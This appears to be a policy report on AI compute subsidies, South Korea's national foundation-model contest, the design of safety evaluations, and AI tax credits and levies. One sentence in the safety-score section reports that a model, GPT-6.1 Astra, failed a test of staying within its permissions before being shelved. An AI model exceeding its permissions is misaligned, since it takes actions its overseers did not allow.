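The model by Jensen and colleagues, in which developers divide their compute between performance and safety, has the risk of disaster at its centre. The developers compete for one prize, and each also decides how much compute to buy. These are the symbols in the model:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xₚ and Xₛ | Compute a developer uses for performance and for safety |
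| p | The performance of its system |
| s | The odds that it does not cause a disaster |
| B and A | Its productivity in performance work and in safety work |
| β and α | How quickly performance and safety improve with more compute |
| θ | How much harder safety becomes as performance rises |
| q | Its chance of winning the prize |
| σ | The probability that no disaster happens |
| d | What a disaster would cost it |
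| r | The price of a unit of compute |

Two formulas turn compute into performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

If β is 0.5, four times as much performance compute doubles performance. Jensen and colleagues chose this kind of formula because AI performance has tended to follow it in experiments. They had less evidence that safety follows it, mainly some safety benchmark results. The last part of the second formula represents the safety tax, which disappears when θ is zero or negative.

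The chance of winning is a developer's share of everyone's performance:

qᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The subscript i stands for any one of the n developers. A developer with twice the performance of its only competitor has a two-thirds chance of winning.

Odds of s to 1 mean that a developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s ÷ (1 + s), so odds of 9 to 1 mean 90%. Jensen and colleagues combine these probabilities in two ways. In the first, called independent risks, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so the probability of safety is the product of all the developers' probabilities. If two developers each have odds of 9 to 1, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the probability of safety is the average of the developers' probabilities, weighted by their chances of winning. In the same example, it is 90%.

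The prize is worth 1, and a disaster destroys it. A developer's expected payoff is:

uᵢ = σᵢqᵢ − (1 − σ) × dᵢ − r × (Xₛ + Xₚ)

Here σᵢ is the probability of safety if developer i wins. If the risks are independent, σᵢ equals the overall probability of safety, σ, whichever developer wins. The first part of the formula is the expected prize, the second is the expected loss from a disaster, and the third is the cost of compute.

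Suppose each of the two developers in the example spends 0.08 on compute and would lose 0.5 in a disaster. If the risks are independent, each expects to gain 0.405 from the prize, lose 0.095 to disasters and pay 0.08 for compute, for an expected payoff of 0.23. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the expected payoff is 0.32.

Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could gain by changing only its own. They then vary the price of compute and measure how the probability of safety changes.

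### When cheaper compute makes developers less safe

The first of their four claims concerns identical developers that all pay the same price. A higher compute price then makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. When that condition holds, a subsidy for every developer reduces safety. When θ is below α/β, the subsidy improves it. (The paper's introduction has a sentence that states this condition the other way round, but the formal claim and the equations agree on the version given here.)

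This is because one per cent more safety compute raises the odds of safety by about α per cent, while one per cent more performance compute lowers them by about θβ per cent, since a more capable system is harder to make safe. If a developer increases both in proportion, the odds fall when θβ is greater than α, which is the same condition.

Multiplying both kinds of compute by c changes the odds of safety as follows:

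new odds = old odds × c^(α − θβ)

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1, and the developer uses four times as much compute for each purpose.

| θ | Odds after the increase | Probability of not causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 6.4 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | About 12.7 to 1 | 93% |

At θ = 1.5, a developer that quadrupled its performance compute would need eight times as much safety compute to keep its odds at 9 to 1.

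This calculation shows only how safety scales. It is not an equilibrium, because real developers could change the split between safety and performance when the price changes. In a fuller example that allows for this, again with invented values, two identical developers face independent risks, would each lose 0.5 in a disaster, and start with odds of 9 to 1. Halving the price of compute lowers each developer's odds to about 8.4 to 1 at θ = 1.5 and raises them to about 10.1 to 1 at θ = 0.5.

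At θ = 1.5, the developers slightly more than double their safety compute and increase performance compute by about 79%. They put a larger share into safety because an accident has become more likely, but this does not fully offset their systems' greater capability. The change is modest, but its direction is still consistent with the first claim.

Nobody has measured θ for leading AI systems, so the claim does not yet show whether general subsidies are good for safety. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. That is weak evidence about catastrophes, since a chatbot that refuses harmful requests may still be hard to control once it is far more capable.

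### Subsidising one developer

A government can also offer one developer a lower price than its competitors pay. The second claim is that a large enough subsidy of this kind can bring the probability of a safe outcome as close to 100% as the government likes, provided the developers would lose something in a disaster.

Unless θ is low, a small subsidy reduces safety. The recipient buys more performance, which makes its own system harder to keep safe, while its competitor can still win and has reason to neglect safety to keep up. As the subsidy grows, the competitor falls too far behind to have a realistic chance of winning. The recipient then needs less performance to win and can use its cheap compute for safety.

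Most governments could not afford a subsidy that large, so the other two claims are about who should receive a moderate one. In the examples, the recipient pays half its competitor's price for compute. The third claim covers developers that differ in productivity, B. If θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety, and under independent risks it is better to support the less productive one. Supporting the more productive one would widen the gap and push its competitor to invest less in safety.

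If θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Subsidising the more productive one then works better, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure on it. In an example where that developer is twice as productive as the other, this is the best policy when θ is moderately high, but giving no subsidy is safer when θ is higher still.

The fourth claim concerns developers that disagree about A, and so about how hard safety is. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes A is low, meaning that a given level of safety takes a lot of compute. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy while the other does not, then supporting the more safety-conscious developer is better whatever the other values in the model.

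A small difference in beliefs does not guarantee that supporting the more careful developer is safer. In the example behind the claim, A is really 10, and one developer knows this while the other thinks A is higher. If the second developer is only somewhat overconfident, supporting it can be safer than supporting the first. The first is the better choice in every case only when the second is extremely overconfident.

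An appendix to the paper tests another meaning of carefulness, in which one developer expects to lose more from a disaster. Here too, supporting the less careful developer is often better. If the careful developer gets the subsidy, its competitor falls behind and cuts safety to stay in the race, and the careful developer may not be able to add enough safety to make up for this. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, it gains a lead and can spend more on safety. The careful developer is then behind, but it gives up less safety to catch up than its competitor would, because it fears a disaster more.

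| Difference between the developers | Any developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One is more productive | Support the less productive one if θ is low, and the more productive one if θ is high enough | Support the more productive one if θ is above −1 |
| One believes safety is harder to achieve | Even a large difference does not settle the choice | Support that developer if the difference is large enough |
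| One expects a disaster to cost it more | Support the other developer if θ is low; otherwise the answer depends on the remaining values | Mostly the same, with some exceptions when θ is near zero |

The table shows which of two developers is the better one to subsidise, but not whether subsidising either is better than giving no subsidy. It also assumes that both developers want the prize and value safety mainly because a disaster would destroy the prize. A developer that cared only about safety would not join the race for performance, so the argument against subsidising it would not apply.

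To justify giving a developer cheaper compute, a funder would need to know how competitors would react, as well as whether the developer has a good safety reputation. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts that a developer receives in return for promising a certain level of safety, but their model does not include such promises.

### How far the results apply to real subsidies

Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically instead of proving them. Their program starts with a set of choices and repeatedly finds each developer's best response to the others until the choices stop changing. They ran it for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every combination they tried, so a claim could still be false for an untested combination. The formula for scaling up compute is exact because it follows from the definitions of performance and safety.

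The number of developers is also fixed, so none can enter when compute becomes cheaper or leave when a competitor receives a subsidy. This is a serious gap for voucher schemes, which often aim to help new companies start. If risks are independent and the other two developers don't change their behaviour, adding a third with 9 to 1 odds of being safe would lower the overall probability of safety from 81% to about 73%. Other models address the separate question of how many developers a government should support.

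Another limitation is that the second claim depends on a fixed prize, worth 1 however capable the winning system is. A real developer with a secure lead might still spend its subsidy on performance, because a better system could earn it more or because it might want advanced AI sooner.

Compute is also the only input in the model, and developers can buy as much as they want at the going price. In a shortage, a subsidy could move chips from one developer to another or raise suppliers' prices without adding to the total supply.

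Existing vouchers are much too small to have the effect described in the second claim on leading developers. Beijing E-Town's annual cap is 20 million yuan (about $3 million), while Anthropic spends billions of dollars on compute. The vouchers matter more to small companies, but no published study shows whether they lead those companies to do more or less safety work.

Beijing E-Town could use data from its own applicants to test whether a lower price changes the share of compute that companies use for safety tests. Companies below the voucher cap pay 30% less for each extra GPU hour, while companies above it receive a lump sum and pay full price for each extra hour. The zone could ask both groups what share of their compute went to safety tests before and after the voucher began, then compare the changes. Companies above the cap are bigger, so the comparison would work best among those just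 above and just below it.

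## Compute awarded by measured results

South Korea allocates compute through an elimination contest. The government provides processors to teams led by AI companies, scores the models they build and stops supporting the teams that fall short. This gives each team a strong reason to improve, before the next evaluation, on whatever the government measures.

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest, its national AI foundation model project, in June 2025 to reduce dependence on foreign AI. According to 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편*, the original target was 95% of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months. The target would therefore rise whenever a foreign company released a better model.

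### From five teams to three

In August 2025 the ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Three of them took government processors that year. According to the Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, the award was either 512 Nvidia B200 processors or 1,024 of another type.

The ministry planned to remove one team at the first evaluation, in January 2026, but removed two. NC AI had the lowest total score. Naver Cloud was in the top four, but the ministry disqualified it for breaking the project's originality rule, as ZDNet Korea's *정부, 'K-AI' 2차 평가 재정비* explains. Teams had to train their models from scratch, and the ministry found that Naver Cloud had fine-tuned existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald.

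The ministry then opened an extra place to bring the number of teams back to four. Naver Cloud and NC AI did not want to re-enter, and neither did Kakao, which had not made the original five. An industry insider told Korea JoongAng Daily that many companies saw little to gain for the risk (*Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026).

The place went to Motif Technologies, which narrowly beat Trillion Labs, another start-up. Digital Today reports that Motif received 768 B200 processors, 1.75 billion won to build its own training data and 10 billion won for data purchased jointly. Motif started a month after the others, so the ministry gave it a month longer to finish. In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, leaving LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage.

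### What a place in the next round is worth

Each remaining team gets about 1,000 B200 processors for the second half of 2026. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) gives the figure as 1,000 per team. Some other reports could suggest that the teams share 1,000, such as The Asia Business Daily's *Government: Upstage, SKT, and LG Advance in Second Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026), which has the subheading "1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs to Be Provided to Three Teams".

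The cost supports the reading that each team gets its own 1,000 processors. A ministry official estimated that six months' rental would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team and 120 billion won in total, as 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Running 1,000 processors for six months provides about 4.4 million GPU hours, so the price would be about $7 per GPU hour. If the three teams shared 1,000 processors, the price would be about $20 per GPU hour, which is hard to believe.

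Each award is more than four times the largest one from the UK's Sovereign AI fund. Awards are all or nothing, so a small difference in score near the cutoff can decide whether a team receives 40 billion won.

### How Motif came first on an index and last overall

The August evaluation allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to assessments by ten outside experts and 25 to assessments by users. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of international tests run by a benchmarking company, and 15 from tests by the government's National Information Society Agency (NIA). A panel of 49 heads of AI start-ups awarded 15 of the user points, and 185 members of the public awarded the other 10.

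The ministry released the scores after Motif objected, and 세계일보's *벤치마크 1위 모티프, '독파모' 탈락* lists them by category. Each user score below is the total minus the other categories.

| Team | Outside index (25) | NIA tests (15) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
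| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The highest and lowest scores differed by 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 among experts and 5 among users. Motif scored 4 points higher than LG AI Research on benchmarks but 2.4 lower with experts and 4.8 lower with users, so it finished 3.2 points behind.

Motif's model scored 47 on the outside index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif questioned how its 16-point lead over LG AI Research had shrunk to about four points in the published scores. Those scores are close to the index divided by four, as if 100 on the index would earn the full 25 points. No model in the world was near 100, so the teams' scores fell within a small part of the available range.

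Another reasonable scoring formula would have moved LG AI Research to last place, even with the same models, tests and weights. If the best team had received all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with 78.9 points and LG AI Research with 77.7.

The user panels' scores also determined who stayed and who left. Without them, Motif would have been second, 0.1 points behind Upstage, and LG AI Research would again have been last. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge of the project, said, however, that no single category had decided the outcome.

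Motif asked whether users had tested the models without knowing who made them, because a famous brand could have influenced the scores users gave. LG and SK Telecom are well known in South Korea, but Upstage is a start-up and scored almost as well with users. Brand recognition is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in user scores, although Upstage's work with Daum, a popular internet portal, may have made its model more familiar.

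The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and published them in advance. This is a good defence of the weights, since Motif knew that 60 points would come from experts and users, but a weaker one of the panels, because the published scores do not show whether testing was blind or how much individual testers disagreed.

*배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"* (서, 2026) reports that the ministry's review of the objection focused on whether the procedure had been unfair. Motif said it wanted more transparency and was not trying to regain its place. In October the ministry still planned to make its final choice from the same three teams.

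South Korea eliminated the team with the best benchmark score because other teams had more useful products. This is evidence against the simple form of the worry about measured results, that a government rewards benchmark scores and gets nothing else. But usefulness is also a kind of performance, and the user scores did not measure external harm.

### Tuning models to the tests

Training a model on questions that resemble a benchmark's can raise its score without making the model much better. According to industry sources quoted by 서 (2026) in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*, the American data company AfterQuery approached teams in the contest in July 2026 with an offer of this kind, saying that its data and methods could improve their scores on particular benchmarks. Nobody has publicly shown that a team accepted.

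The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence that models had systematically memorised answers or fitted the tests too closely, so the ministry left the scores unchanged. However, Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers to its questions. It could recognise crude copying but would struggle to detect months of practice on similar problems, which can also build real skill.

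It is unclear from the scores whether Motif tuned its model to the outside index. The model came first on the index and last on the NIA tests, as one would expect if it had been tuned. But the teams were only 0.7 points apart on the NIA tests. Those tests also include Korean-language questions, which the index lacks, so Motif's model may just have been weaker in Korean.

Members of two surviving teams told 서 that the final evaluation could use different weights, and one wanted benchmarks to count for less. Both teams had scored below Motif on the index, so they had an interest in that change. Their argument still has merit, because SBS's *독파모 글로벌 평가 '이변'* reports that replacing major tests in the index can move a model's score by 10 to 20 points, as large as the gap between first and last place in August.

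*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026) reports that one academic proposed using outside indexes as a pass mark or giving them at most 20–30% of the total. Their current weight of 25% is already within that range, so only the pass mark would be a clear change. Other academics recommended using a wider mix of tests and documenting the exact model version each panel used.

In November 2026, LG AI Research released a new model free of charge and said that performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70% since July, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). These are the company's own tests, and the gain could reflect real improvement, closer attention to benchmarks after a poor result, or both.

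### How many points depended on safety

Safety was a small part of the August evaluation. The NIA tests covered seven areas, which Money Today (2026) lists as mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions. The ministry's published scores combine all seven. If each area counted equally, safety would have been worth about 2.1 of the 100 points, and safety and reliability together about 4.3.

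None of the nine tests in the outside index was mainly about safety. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'* (서, 2026) lists tests of office work, banking tasks, coding, science, reasoning and knowledge. One of them also checks how often a model invents facts, which matters for reliability but covers few of the ways a model could cause serious harm.

The experts may also have given credit for safety. The ministry praised LG AI Research's model for reliability and risk management, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The experts gave LG AI Research their highest score, 29.5 points, which was only 0.2 more than SK Telecom's. The published results do not show how much of that score came from managing risk. The documented credit for safety is therefore a share of 15 points, plus any credit the experts gave.

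With equal weights in the NIA tests, a team that raised its safety result from 80% to 100% would gain about 0.4 points, while a two-point rise on the outside index would gain it 0.5. A team that failed every safety question could make up the loss with about nine more points on the index, which is less than Motif's lead over Upstage.

This is the problem of measured and unmeasured tasks again, except that the funder measured some aspects of safety but gave them little weight. The teams may have done far more safety work than the scores required, but the contest gave them little extra reason to.

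### A prize that changed during the contest

The ministry originally planned to choose two finalists by the end of 2026 and give each of them 1,000 processors. *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (조, 2026) reports that it now expects to choose them in mid-February 2027. In October officials were still discussing the criteria with the teams. LG AI Research aims to complete its model by January. If the ministry settles the criteria late, the teams will have little time to respond to any points it adds for safety.

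The final round also matters less than it once did, because the government has announced a much larger second programme. Its 2027 budget proposal includes 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for models closer to the world's best. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won for training data. The government would take shares in return, and companies would have to match its investment with private money.

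Officials plan to invite applications once parliament passes the budget, and the work should start in March 2027. The aim is to compete with the leading Chinese models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public. Ryu thinks it is unrealistic to match the spending of the largest American companies.

This programme grew out of the view that the contest spreads resources too thinly. On August 13, Motif had a score of 47 on the outside index, compared with 61–63 for the leading American models. The government estimated that meeting its 95% target would have required a score above 57. Companies and experts the ministry consulted agreed that dividing processors among several teams would not close the gap.

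The government first considered giving the new programme to the contest's two finalists. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that this could have looked like favouritism, since each would have gone from about 1,000 processors to more than 10,000, according to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐*. Any company will now be able to apply, but the ministry may give the finalists some advantage.

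As with the renewal of fixed grants, that possible advantage could matter more to teams than the contest's own prize. Suppose that becoming a finalist raised a team's chance of winning the new award from 30% to 50% (both figures are invented). The increase would bring the team 2,000 more processors on average, twice what it would receive directly from the contest. If there is no such advantage, much of the pressure to win the final round disappears.

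Teams have complained about the uncertainty. A start-up employee told 세계일보 that companies had put major resources into the project and would bear all the risk if policy kept changing. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*, Ryu answered that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support. Unreliable support gives teams less reason to chase benchmark scores, and equally less reason to invest in safety methods that take more than six months to work.

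### A pass mark instead of a ranking

South Korea uses a different rule for medical and biological AI models. Two consortia, one led by the medical AI company Lunit and the other by the university KAIST, started building these models in November 2025. Each had to score at least 70 points in an interim evaluation to keep its processors. Both scored above 80, so the ministry continued to provide each with 256 B200 processors until early September 2026, according to Digital Today.

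Under this rule, one consortium's success does not threaten the other's support. A team that expects 85 points can spend another month on safety tests without losing support, as long as it stays above 70. In the elimination contest, a competitor may always score higher, so teams have reason to spend any spare time raising their scores. The two schemes also differ in size and subject, and no published data show whether the medical teams did more safety work.

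If a pass mark is too low, weak teams continue to receive support. Both consortia passed easily, but that does not show whether the mark was demanding. Teams also have no financial reason to improve once they are comfortably above the mark. A government could address this by raising the mark at each stage and announcing the new level early.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Nobody has measured whether evaluation dates lead AI teams to cut safety work. The closest well-known evidence comes from US drug regulation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which commits to deciding most applications within a set time.

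In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied new drugs approved between 1950 and 2005. They examined whether review deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, then compared the safety records of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

Approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those weeks had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with other drugs. If a hypothetical 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10% of these would be. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

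FDA officials replied that the data contained wrong dates for some drugs and that their own analysis found no significant difference. The researchers corrected the errors and stood by their conclusion. A further analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

Difficult drugs may explain part of the pattern, because they take longer to review and may be more dangerous whatever the timetable. But the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review, so difficulty is a less convincing explanation, though still a possible one.

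The evidence applies only indirectly to compute contests, because the FDA's deadline limited an independent reviewer's time, while the Korean deadline limits the developers' time. An AI team can also submit a model for scoring without releasing it to the public. The drug studies give more reason to worry about the ministry's evaluators, who must score several models within weeks and may miss faults that a longer examination would find.

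### The case for stopping projects early

Contests can save money that would otherwise go to weak projects. The ministry estimates that supporting all five original teams with 1,000 processors each would cost about 200 billion won every six months, compared with 120 billion for three. A fixed multi-year grant would have committed the government to the larger amount before it had seen any results.

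Staged awards could also help with safety. The Korean teams receive more compute at each stage, up from 768 processors to about 1,000 in 2026 alone, and each increase follows an evaluation. A government could use that evaluation to check whether a team can control its current model before giving it the compute to train a stronger one.

Ryu also cites Motif's model, which ranked tenth in the world on the outside index in August and was the best from any country except the United States and China. This result is hard to use as evidence for elimination, because the ministry removed Motif days later. Motif was also not one of the original five teams, and entered only because the first cut had removed too many.

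The two evaluations show how unreliable early results can be. LG AI Research came first in all three categories in January, then third overall and last on the outside index in August. The ministry changed some of the tests in between, so the rankings are not fully comparable. But if a team's position can change this much in seven months, a contest that removes a team at each stage will sometimes remove one that would later have done best.

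An eliminated company loses compute, and its reputation can suffer too. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, cites an industry official who said people might see eliminated companies as technically weak. A company that fears this has another reason to put visible results first.

### What a safety score would have to measure

A government that can score coding and customer satisfaction can also score safety. The hardest part is choosing tests that a team can pass only by making its model safer. A fixed list of dangerous questions would not be enough, because a team could get full marks by training its model to refuse just those questions, or to refuse everything.

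A better score would combine several kinds of test. Independent experts would try to get dangerous help from the model, with enough time to invent new methods, while other testers checked that it still answered harmless questions. If a team planned to publish its model's weights, the experts would also have to remove the model's safeguards and test it again, because users could remove them too. For models that act on their own, testers would need to set realistic tasks and check whether the models stayed within their permissions. GPT-6.1 Astra failed this kind of test before OpenAI shelved it.

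Detecting rare failures takes many trials. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent trials without failing. If it fails once in 10,000 attempts, that chance rises to 90%, and testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A contest can therefore distinguish teams by their common faults much more reliably than by their risk of causing a catastrophe.

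The evaluators would need more access than Artificial Analysis had. They could ask for training records, earlier test results and a list of known faults, and keep some tests secret until the evaluation. They also couldn't deduct points for every fault a team reports, or the team that looked least carefully for problems would get the best score. A fairer rule would give credit for finding and fixing faults and heavily penalise hiding them.

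How points are weighted matters as much as what is tested. South Korea's lottery fund, which distributes money to public bodies partly according to performance, shows how weighting can go wrong. One programme earned 3.6 extra points for publicity but lost only 0.8 for two breaches of its obligations, as 김 reports in *정부, 복권기금 배분 조정폭 40%로 확대 추진*. Small differences in score can also move large sums. The fund's four lowest-ranked recipients were within 0.79 points of each other, and one of them lost 27 billion won in the adjustment for 2027.

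The AI contest already has a rule that avoids this kind of trade-off. Naver Cloud's total score was high enough to continue, but those points could not make up for breaking the originality rule. The ministry could treat safety the same way by setting a minimum that every team must meet before its other points count. It would have to announce the general scope of the tests at the start of a stage so that teams could plan, and allow time to re-examine results close to the minimum.

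## Tax credits, levies and fees priced by risk

A government can also influence developers through the tax system, without deciding which of them should get compute. The term "AI taxes" covers three different designs, though public debate often treats them as one. A safety tax credit lowers the cost of a developer's own safety work. A levy on compute, tokens or revenue raises money that can pay for public safety work. A risk fee charges a developer more when an assessor judges its systems to be more dangerous.

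The right rate for a tax depends partly on its purpose. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a tax meant to change behaviour should roughly equal the cost of the harm caused by a little more of the activity, while a tax meant to raise money only has to cover a budget. They also note that both kinds are politically attractive because the US Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other bills need a supermajority in the Senate.

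### A credit for additional safety research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. A developer would qualify only if it spent more on this research than in the previous year. It would also have to publish its findings, except where security required redactions, and maintain a publicly available policy on how it manages risk. The credit would end after ten years.

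Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million. If the credit applies only to the increase, the developer gets $10 million back and pays $30 million for $40 million of extra research.

The proposal can be read in other ways, though. *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the plan, includes an example by Haykel in which a fictional company calculates 25% of all its qualifying spending. Haykel describes the result as income on which the company pays no tax. That is worth much less than a credit of the same amount, because exempting $10 million of income at the US corporate rate of 21% saves only $2.1 million.

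| Reading of the proposal | Value to the developer | Its net cost for the extra $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on the increase | $10 million | $30 million |
| Credit on all spending, once it exceeds last year's | $35 million | $5 million |
| Tax exemption worked out on the increase | $2.1 million | $37.9 million |
| Tax exemption worked out on all spending | $7.35 million | $32.65 million |

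A credit on all spending would create a cliff. A developer that spent $100 million again would get nothing, but one that spent a dollar more would get about $25 million, nearly all of it for research it was already doing. The first reading fits best with Haykel's statement that the credit should encourage new research rather than subsidise existing work.

Even that version has a weakness, because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline. If the developer stays at $140 million, it gets no credit in the second year. If it keeps increasing its spending, each extra dollar this year earns 25 cents now but reduces next year's credit by 25 cents, a net gain of only about 2 cents at a 10% annual discount rate. It could do better by alternating between $100 million and $180 million, which averages the same $140 million but earns a $20 million credit every second year.

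A fixed baseline would solve this problem. With a baseline of $100 million, the developer would receive $10 million in every year that it spent $140 million. But the baseline would become a less accurate estimate of what the developer would have spent without the credit, because budgets in this industry grow quickly. A developer that triples its research budget can double its safety spending and collect a large credit, even though safety's share of the budget has fallen by a third.

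Despite these flaws, a credit can change a developer's choice between testing and training, which a fixed grant cannot. In the earlier worked example, a developer with 4 to spend could buy extra testing, for a plan worth 43.2, or extra training, for a plan worth 44.4. A grant did not change that choice. A 25% credit would return 1 of the 4 spent on testing and raise the value of that plan to 44.2, still slightly less than the training plan. Any rate above 30% would make testing the better choice.

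### Relabelled research and companies without profits

A tax credit rewards any work that the tax authority accepts as safety research. The proposal lists eight areas, including alignment, data privacy and human-AI collaboration. Human-AI collaboration could cover much ordinary product design, and some alignment work also makes a model easier to sell.

If the developer in the example moved $40 million of existing product research into its safety accounts, it would report the same rise from $100 million to $140 million and collect the same $10 million without doing any more safety work. A baseline that moves each year offers some protection, because the developer would have to relabel still more work before it could claim again.

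The duty to publish also helps, since outsiders could judge whether the research was about safety, though not whether the developer would have done it without the credit. In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel (2025) complain that part of the industry's small investment in safety is already "safety-washing". According to a summary on Arbel's website, they would redesign existing research credits to favour safety, give credits to consumers who choose safe AI, and penalise developers that do not comply. The penalties would help where a developer does not want a credit, but officials would still have to define what is safe.

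An ordinary credit only reduces a tax bill, so a company without taxable profit gets no immediate benefit from it. If a start-up can carry forward a $10 million credit but will not owe tax for five years, the credit is worth about $6.2 million today at a 10% discount rate. A large company with taxable profits gets the full amount straight away.

Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that operate at a loss. If the credit were refundable, the government would pay the start-up $10 million in cash. If it were transferable, the start-up could sell it to a profitable company, perhaps for $9 million. Either change would help the companies most likely to run short of money for testing, but it would also let a company with no tax bill profit from relabelling.

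### Levies that pay for public safety work

New York has passed a levy to fund AI oversight. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the state's amended RAISE Act, describes a new office that will monitor developers and collect reports of safety incidents. From January 2027, large developers must each pay a pro rata share of the office's operating costs. The levy applies to developers that had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

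In New York, the amount developers pay depends on the office's costs. If the levy is instead a percentage of revenue, the safety budget rises and falls with the industry's revenue. A 1% levy would have raised $163 million from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, then $169 million in the third quarter alone.

Even a small levy could greatly increase public budgets for safety. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing, was due to receive at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Faivre and Cen. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue for one quarter would raise $16.9 million.

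A budget tied to revenue would also shrink in a slump, cutting public safety work just when developers short of money might be cutting their own. A price war could shrink the budget even while AI use was growing. If the price of a token halved and sales rose by 50%, a levy on revenue would bring in 25% less, while a fixed charge per token would bring in 50% more. The government could save some of the money from good years to cover bad ones, but it would have to reserve the levy for safety by law. Otherwise, as Faivre and Cen point out, the money could go to unrelated spending.

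A flat levy does almost nothing to reward the safer developer. If two companies each earn $10 billion, a 1% levy costs each of them $100 million. If one spends $1 billion on safety and the other $100 million, the careful company's costs are still $900 million higher after the levy. In the earlier example of the fast and careful plans, a 3% levy on the prize would shrink the fast plan's lead only from 5.4 to 5.2. Any larger benefit has to come from how the government spends the money, for example on research that every developer can use or on inspectors who find faults.

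A levy on compute can penalise safety work because it raises the price of a GPU hour used for testing as much as one used for training. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a higher price for everyone makes a safe outcome more likely only if safety becomes much harder to achieve as performance rises. Exempting safety tests would avoid the penalty, but labs could then relabel other work as safety testing.

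### What current proposals would tax and fund

Most of the U.S. proposals would spend the money on something other than safety. The U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three Democrats introduced in the House in August, would tax large AI companies to create jobs. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) from Rep. Greg Casar's office. The money would go to work such as building homes and caring for children.

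The bill's tax rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or lower, and would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). This rule suits a jobs programme, since the budget grows when more people need work, but it would be a poor way to fund safety because AI can become more dangerous while unemployment stays low. Osmonbekov also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, which the government would redistribute.

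Casar wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should measure computing power as well as tokens, so that companies can't manipulate their token counts. A separate House bill would charge data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Its sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as housing and public lands, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxable use.

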